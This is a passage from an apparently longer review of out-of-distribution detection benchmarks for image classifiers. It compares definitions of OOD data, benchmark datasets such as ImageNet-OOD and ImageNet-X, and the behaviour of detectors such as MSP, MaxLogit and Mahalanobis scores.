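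| EOE | 93.1% | 67.9% | 77.1% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% |
| CoOp | 92.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% |

The nine methods score 12 to 23 points lower on ImageNet-X than on the common outliers, even though ImageNet-X has only half as many ID classes. The gap between the best and worst methods grows from 4.5 to 13.5 points. NegLabel scores highest on the common outliers but second lowest on ImageNet-X, possibly because it selects its extra words by their distance from the ID names, and many ImageNet-X outliers are very close to an ID class.

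The saturation claim therefore holds for the common outlier sets but not for conventional benchmarks in general, since eight of the nine methods score lower on the existing hard sets than on ImageNet-X. The case for ImageNet-X is its control over image sources, not its difficulty. Detection can still be unreliable on saturated sets. In the 2026 results, NegLabel has a far-outlier AUROC of 94.9% but an FPR95 of 23.7%, so almost a quarter of those outliers still pass as ID.

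ImageNet-X also does not resolve the overlap objection, because its outliers are ordinary ImageNet classes, such as dog breeds, which web-trained models have almost certainly seen. It measures how well a model separates its task's classes from similar, familiar ones.

### What a fair test of novelty would need

A fair test of novel outliers would need evidence that the classes were absent from pretraining. Developers could search the pretraining collection and remove every image and caption related to the outlier classes before training. Alternatively, the test could use objects that did not exist, or that nobody had photographed, when the developers collected the data. These objects must also be of a new kind, since a new telephone model, for example, may look much like older ones.

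The ID images would need the same source and date as the outliers. Otherwise a detector could separate old photographs from new ones without recognising the objects. The test should also withhold the outliers' names and include familiar outliers that are equally similar to the ID classes. Comparing detection of the familiar and unfamiliar outliers would then show how much prior exposure matters.

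No image benchmark yet seems to meet all these conditions. Species comes close for networks trained only on ImageNet-21K, though broad training classes such as "newt" cover some of its animals. The bacterial DNA test uses discovery dates, and an image test could do the same. Lin and colleagues report negligible overlap between their data and the training sets of open models, but their benchmark shows common objects in unusual forms or settings and does not test new classes.

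Li and colleagues suggest testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite pictures. Noda and colleagues tried satellite pictures of 62 kinds of building and land use, treating half as outliers. The nine methods scored between 51% and 56%, barely above chance. But CLIP without extra training classified only 20% to 23% of the ID pictures correctly. The ID classes in specialised images are unfamiliar too, so a low score may reflect poor classification rather than poor outlier detection.

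In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) define out-of-distribution concepts as those a model fails to recognise, rather than those it has not seen. Their OODConceptBench has 30,752 images for concepts in seven categories, including "time-lagged" concepts, which are affected by change over time. They count a concept as recognised if the similarity between the image and the concept's name exceeds a threshold set separately for each model. Recognition rates for 37 models range from 1.3% to 79.8%, and newer models are not consistently better.

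This benchmark does not test novelty, because Luo and colleagues do not check whether the concepts were in each model's training data, and a model can fail on a concept it has seen many times. The harder half of the benchmark may contain mislabelled images as well as difficult ones. Luo and colleagues chose its 14,285 images for their low similarity to the assigned concept according to one CLIP model, and a wrong picture from a web search would also have low similarity.

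## Whether a new class is a new distribution

The name "out-of-distribution" refers to a probability distribution, but the benchmarks use labels to decide which images are outliers. An image of an orchid is an outlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier by either standard. An image from a new class that is similar to the training classes can be an outlier by label but not by distribution, and some researchers doubt that such classes belong in an out-of-distribution test.

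### Three definitions and a pickup truck

Under a probability definition, an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is very unlikely under P(X), the distribution of the training images. Under a label definition, it is OOD if its correct label is not on the training list. Zhang and colleagues use the label definition in OpenOOD v1.5. Under a failure definition, an image is OOD if the model should not be relied on to classify it. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a precise version, adopted in some recent work, in which an image is in-distribution (ID) if the model classifies it correctly and OOD if it does not.

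CIFAR-10's label definitions exclude pickup trucks from both the automobile and truck classes, so a photograph of a pickup is out-of-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

The same conclusion follows from the failure definition, because the classifier can only output one of its ten classes and all ten are wrong. Whether to rely on the output still depends on its use. For example, a system that keeps a robot away from moving vehicles can safely act on either "automobile" or "truck", but a system that estimates the load on a bridge cannot.

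The probability definition is harder to apply. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were supposed to reject pickups, so in principle the process that produced the dataset almost never yields one. But an image of a pickup has the same wheels, windows, road and 32×32 format as thousands of training images, so a model that estimates P(X) from those images will probably rate it as ordinary. Whether a pickup counts as out-of-distribution then depends on how finely the model distinguishes between vehicles.

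*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this dependence with a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model that represents each breed separately assigns any given dog breed a probability 100 times lower than any given cat breed, so it scores every dog as more anomalous than every cat. Someone who wants to detect other kinds of animal should model only the two broad categories, but the data alone cannot determine which level of detail is right.

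Li and colleagues also point out that probability density depends on how the data are represented. If brightness is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the values 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If a camera records the square of the brightness instead, the density at the value recorded for 0.1 is nine times the density at the value recorded for 0.9, although the scenes are the same. A threshold on density can therefore flag different images depending on the file format.

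The next table applies the definitions to four images. The second and third show large trucks, which are a CIFAR-10 class.

| Image shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier | Probability definition | Label definition | Failure definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pickup truck | Probably ID | OOD | OOD |
| A watercolour of a truck, classified as "truck" | OOD | ID | ID |
| An ordinary photograph of a truck, classified as "ship" | ID | ID | OOD |
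| An orchid | OOD | OOD | OOD |

Every image from a new class is OOD under both the label and failure definitions, since no classifier can give it its correct label. The definitions differ only on images from known classes, but the difference can be large. The small CIFAR-100 network in OpenOOD v1.5 classifies 77.3% of its test images correctly, so almost 23% of them are ID under the label definition but OOD under the failure definition. With a better network, the set of images that are OOD under the failure definition would change.

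### Too alike, or not alike enough

One criticism of the closest pairs is that they test only open-set recognition, the rejection of unknown classes. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers usually test OOD detection on images from different datasets and open-set recognition on images from different categories. Yang and colleagues follow this division in the first version of OpenOOD, where the open-set recognition tests include splits of CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes and of CIFAR-100 into two halves.

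By that division, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 looks more like open-set recognition than OOD detection. Two standard open-set tests, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, use the same two datasets. The classifier trains on four CIFAR-10 classes and must reject 10 or 50 classes from CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC for MSP of 93.8% on CIFAR+10 and 90.2% on CIFAR+50 with an ordinary ResNet-18.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky argue that a network trained to separate dogs from vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as a new class or as an unusual member of the class "animal". They call the second case a semantically grounded covariate shift. Similarly, nothing in a CIFAR-10 classifier's training requires it to separate dogs from other canines, so it may label a wolf "dog".

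The opposite criticism is that the datasets in a pair still differ in ways unrelated to class. Ahmed and Courville cite earlier work showing that every image collection carries traces of how people gathered and processed it, and suggest that the field's methods may only be getting better at detecting these traces. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky raise the same concern about NINCO and OpenImage-O, whose images were checked by hand but come from outside ImageNet.

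Taking the new classes from a plainly different source makes the change of distribution undeniable but adds cues other than class. A shared source avoids those cues but leaves the change open to dispute, so a benchmark designer cannot satisfy both sets of critics. The choice of source depends on which kind of change the detector is supposed to find.

### Ahmed and Courville's case for semantic anomalies

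Ahmed and Courville argue that a detector should look for semantic shift and that a good system should be robust to everything else. A classifier should tolerate a change of camera or image compression, and flagging such changes would only produce false alarms.

What counts as semantic depends on the task, which they call the context. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is anomalous for a scene classifier, but for an object recogniser the bed is ordinary, and lower confidence because of the kitchen would be a bias. They conclude that OOD detection without a stated task is too broad to be meaningful. This is also the best answer to the complaint that a pickup is too close to a truck, because a task that distinguishes the two makes the difference semantic, even if it takes up few pixels.

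In their examples, a website that identifies wildlife should ask an expert about a possible new species, and a diagnostic program should not force an unfamiliar disease into a familiar category. In such cases anomalies are rare, nobody has examples of them in advance, and missing one matters more than raising a false alarm.

For object recognition, they recommend the test described earlier, which holds out one class at a time, and score it by average precision, a form of AUPR. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, MSP averaged 34.9% over the ten rounds. It scored 49.1% with deer as the unknown class but only 14.1% with automobiles, presumably because the classifier confidently labeled them as trucks. The automobile round is the closest of their results to the pickup example, and MSP did little better than chance on it.

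Results from a trivial detector support their choice of test. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussian distributions to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, with no information about objects. Its average precision was above 96% on four of five commonly used outlier sets, although a resizing fault in some of these sets may have helped. When they held out CIFAR-10 classes instead, its mean average precision was 11.2%, close to chance.

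The next table gives the average precision of MSP on their groups of closely related ImageNet classes, with and without rotation prediction in training.

| Group of classes | Chance | Ordinary classifier | With rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hounds | 8.3% | 23.9% | 24.7% |
| 10 cars | 10.0% | 21.5% | 21.7% |
| 9 snakes | 11.1% | 18.6% | 20.2% |
| 6 spiders | 16.7% | 21.2% | 22.9% |
| 6 fungi | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.2% |

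Ahmed and Courville expected rotation prediction to help because a network has to learn an object's shape to tell which way up it is. The gain was 5.3 points on the CIFAR-10 test but at most 1.7 points here, and for some groups the gain is within the variation between runs. Telling one spider from another seems to need more than better recognition of overall shape.

Wang and colleagues accept that a classifier should ideally cope with covariate shift, but point out that real classifiers lose accuracy when images change in style or quality, so an operator may want a warning. Li and colleagues reply that image networks are designed to give the same output despite such changes, for instance when an object moves within the frame, so using that output to detect the changes works against the design.

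### What detectors respond to

If semantic shift is the target, the next thing to establish is whether detectors respond to it. ImageNet-OOD is an outlier set for ImageNet-1K classifiers that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built for this purpose. It has 31,807 images in 637 classes, or about 50 per class. They took all of the images from ImageNet-21K, to keep the source the same, and removed doubtful classes as follows:

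1. They started from the classes of the cleaned version, ImageNet-21K-P, and removed the ImageNet-1K classes with all their broader and narrower terms.
2. They removed every kind of organism, because WordNet's hierarchy is unreliable there. For example, "herbivore" is not recorded as a broader term for cattle.
3. They widened each ImageNet-1K class to the most general category that still separates it from the others, and removed candidates that fell inside the wider category.
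4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person can tell apart from ImageNet-1K's by eye, and another 6 hours removing mislabelled images. This step excluded violas, which look like violins unless the two are side by side.

ImageNet-OOD is a clean test of new classes, but only of fairly distinct ones, because it avoids the dispute over close classes by leaving them out. Applied to CIFAR-10, its rules would exclude the pickup, which WordNet lists as a kind of truck, and probably the wolf.

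Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared it with ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet-1K objects, which has covariate shift without new classes. To compare images equally far from the training data, they measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet-1K neighbour, using features from a network trained without labels on a separate photograph collection. They divided each set into 100 groups by distance and computed an AUROC for each group with a ResNet-50.

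At similar distances, the newer detectors flagged restyled pictures of known objects more reliably than pictures of new objects. MSP showed this tendency too, but less strongly. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich did not change the classifier's prediction but shifted the image's rank by almost 40% under ViM and ReAct, a method that caps unusually large activations. Some detectors even responded strongly to covariate shift in networks with random weights, which had not learned any classes.

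The comparison depends on the measure of distance. If the label-free network is less sensitive to artistic style than a ResNet-50, a cartoon and a photograph that it places at the same distance are not equally unusual for the classifier. The evidence from the zoomed ostrich and the untrained networks does not have this weakness, so it makes the overall conclusion more credible than the distance comparison alone would.

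Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They tested a ResNet-50 on separate groups of datasets for each kind of shift and averaged five runs. For semantic shift they used unseen classes from ImageNet-21K-P and unseen species from CUB, a dataset of 200 kinds of bird. For covariate shift they used ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C (ImageNet photographs with corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects) and Waterbirds, which pastes birds from CUB onto new backgrounds.

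| Test (AUROC) | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 80.5% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 64.6% | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| Average, covariate shift | 75.5% | 77.9% | 78.1% |
| New ImageNet classes, hard | 75.0% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| New bird species, hard | 79.4% | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Average, semantic shift | 80.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% |

MaxLogit and Energy are more than 2 points better than MSP at detecting covariate shift, but no better at detecting new classes. Wang and colleagues recommend both scores because they do best across all the tests combined, but nearly all of their advantage comes from images that show known objects. Known objects in the sets of new ImageNet classes would shrink any difference between the scores there, but the scores don't differ on the bird species either.

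Li and colleagues' results for two outlier sets fit the same pattern. The table gives the FPR95 for six networks that classify ImageNet-1K.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, MaxLogit | Textures, MSP | Textures, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.7% | 80.3% | 67.2% | 57.9% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
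| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

MaxLogit is 8 to 14 points better than MSP with every network on close-ups of textures, which differ from ImageNet's photographs in much more than class. On ImageNet-OOD, it is slightly worse than MSP with four networks, level with a fifth, and more than 11 points better with the largest DINOv2 model. So the claim that newer scores don't help with new classes holds for the other five networks but may not hold for the largest pretrained ones.

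Wang and colleagues also measured activations in a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. The largest activations for the other six classes were about the same as for the known classes in early layers and differed only in later layers. House numbers from SVHN produced different activations even in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures. This suggests that a held-out class tests how the network represents objects, while a distant outlier set may also test how it represents texture.

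### Misclassified images and the MSP baseline

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky cite several studies in which no newer detector beats MSP when scored under the failure definition. They attribute the newer detectors' gains on older benchmarks to no longer flagging ID images that the classifier gets wrong, rather than to catching more outliers.

For example, a test might have 100 outliers and 100 ID images, of which the classifier gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Two detectors each flag 60 outliers and 5 of the correctly classified images. The first also flags 15 of the misclassified images, and the second only 5.

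| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Label definition: outliers caught | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Label definition: false alarms | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Failure definition: failures caught | 75 of 120 | 65 of 120 |
| Failure definition: false alarms | 5 of 80 | 5 of 80 |

The two detectors are equally good at finding new classes, but the second looks better under the label definition and worse under the failure definition. Switching from the first to the second would be a mistake for someone who wants to prevent wrong answers.

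Wang and colleagues propose a measure that combines the two aims, called outlier-aware accuracy. At a given threshold, it is the share of all test images that the system handles properly:

$$\text{OAA} = \frac{\text{accepted and classified correctly} + \text{outliers flagged and classified incorrectly}}{\text{all test images}}$$

The system gets credit for a restyled picture of a known object if it accepts the picture and names the object correctly. Averaged over thresholds, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.661 with MSP, 0.658 with MaxLogit and 0.655 with Energy. The differences are tiny, but the three methods rank in the reverse of their order for covariate shift.

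### When restyled images must pass

This sensitivity to style helps explain why nearly all methods did worse in the full-spectrum setting of OpenOOD v1.5, where images such as those in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R count as ID.

The size of the loss depends on how the outliers rank against each kind of ID image. If a share w of the ID images is ordinary and the rest are restyled, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} = w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{restyled}}$$

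Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 75% for new classes against ordinary images. If it scores restyled images as slightly more anomalous than new classes, its AUROC for new classes against restyled images might be 45%. With equal numbers of ordinary and restyled images, the overall AUROC drops 15 points to 60%, although the outliers and the detector haven't changed.

This kind of loss is unsurprising given the figures from Wang and colleagues. MaxLogit separates ordinary ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-R with an AUROC of 86.7%, but from the hard new classes with an AUROC of only 75.1%. A threshold strict enough to catch most images of the new classes would also reject many drawings of familiar objects.

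The standard CIFAR test is still valid, since its ID images and outliers look alike and style offers little help in telling them apart. But a good score shows only that a detector works when style is constant, and the same detector may fail once style varies. Zhang and colleagues find that training on altered copies of the images helps detection in both settings, which fits the idea that a network accustomed to changes of style reacts less to them.

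### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that better scores and cleaner datasets cannot solve the problem, because training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what separates them from unknown ones. Logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain which known class to choose, and feature-based scores measure whether an image's features are far from those seen in training, but neither measures the probability that the image belongs to a new class.

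They demonstrate each failure with small networks. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy, but it gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%. Another network, trained only on automobiles and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. The dog images apparently contained whatever the network used to tell trucks from automobiles, even though dogs look nothing like trucks.

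A classifier can also be uncertain about an image that contains nothing new. Many ImageNet-1K photographs show objects from several classes, and a classifier may reasonably be uncertain which one to predict. When Li and colleagues used logit-based scores to distinguish just these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only around 60%.

To measure how much of the error comes from the features, they trained a linear classifier on features from both ID images and outliers. A real detector has no access to the outliers in advance, so they treat the errors this classifier still makes as irreducible. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%. They then used the outliers to help choose a few dozen or a few hundred directions and restricted the Mahalanobis score to them, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. The best directions for ImageNet-OOD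 worsened detection of textures and wildlife, so nobody could choose one set in advance that works best for every kind of outlier.

Several common remedies fail for related reasons:

- Combining logits and features, as ViM does, gave no consistent gain over using either alone.
- Outlier Exposure made a CIFAR-10 classifier less accurate on corrupted and restyled images, by over 10%.
- Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate how uncertain the model's parameters are. That uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, while the number of unknown classes in the world stays the same. In a small experiment with three known classes, more training data made detection worse.
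- An extra "unknown" class works only for outliers like those in training. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as "unknown", rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

### How far the argument reaches

The central point is sound, and it explains the earlier observation that MSP can miss a wolf. But an imperfect signal can still be useful. A thermometer does not measure infection, yet doctors use it because fever and infection often occur together. On OpenOOD's near sets for CIFAR-10, MSP has an AUROC of 88.0%, far above chance. Showing that detection is unreliable for a certain use requires measuring how often the signal fails to match the target there. The dataset pairs provide that measurement, and Li and colleagues rely on them throughout.

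The small demonstrations are also extreme. A network with two or three classes can discard almost everything about an image, while a network with 1,000 classes has to keep much more. Li and colleagues' own survey of 54 models finds that detection generally improves with accuracy on ImageNet, and they accept that extensive pretraining helps. (In their results, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K do suddenly better on ImageNet-OOD with almost no gain in accuracy. They attribute this to the outliers having been part of the pretraining data.)

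"Irreducible" is too strong for the linear classifier's errors, because a curved boundary may separate two groups of features that no flat boundary can, and the Mahalanobis score itself produces curved boundaries. Features from earlier layers might also help. One of the examples is also doubtful. Li and colleagues show that logit-based scores do no better than chance on textures labelled "striped", but some of those pictures may show zebras, an ImageNet-1K class.

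Defenders of new-class tests can accept most of the criticism of the detectors and keep the tests. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky find little benefit in newer scores but maintain that detecting new classes matters for systems that collect data and keep learning. Zhang and colleagues defend large benchmarks with separate outlier sets, arguing that splitting one dataset makes the problem smaller and less realistic. Neither group answers the claim that classifiers are not trained to separate known from unknown classes, but they do show that this is a criticism of detectors and not of defining out-of-distribution data by label.

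### What in-distribution data cannot reveal

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, if a share π of the images a system meets are outliers,

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

where p_in and p_out are the densities of ID images and outliers. The training data carry information only about p_in. Even a perfect model of the training images therefore leaves the answer open.

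Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers in place of images. The ID values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and the outliers one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the true ID density flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 86%. A detector that flags only high values is a poor model of the ID data but reaches 92%. If the outliers were centred on −2 instead, the first detector would still score 86% and the second only 8%. The training data are identical in both cases, so a researcher could not use them to choose between the detectors.

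In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) define OOD detection as learnable if an algorithm, given enough ID examples, gets as close as desired to the best detector available to it, whatever the outliers are. They prove that this is impossible if the outliers can be anything, and that overlap between the ID data and the outliers is one cause of failure. They also identify restricted settings in which learning is possible.

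The theorem concerns guarantees over many possible sets of outliers, so it does not limit the score for any one pair of datasets. The overlap result applies only when some images could belong to either class, and even very similar classes may have no such images. Individual 32×32 pictures of pickups and large trucks may be ambiguous, but the CIFAR datasets as a whole seem to overlap little. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and ten labelled images of each CIFAR-10 class, Fort and colleagues reached an AUROC of 99.5%, which would be impossible if many of the images were indistinguishable.

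The ten images provide information about where the outliers lie, which the ordinary test does not provide. A network can also give nearly the same features to classes whose images do not overlap, as the ResNet-18 did with dogs and cats. For similar classes, this loss of detail inside the network is a more likely obstacle than real overlap between the images.
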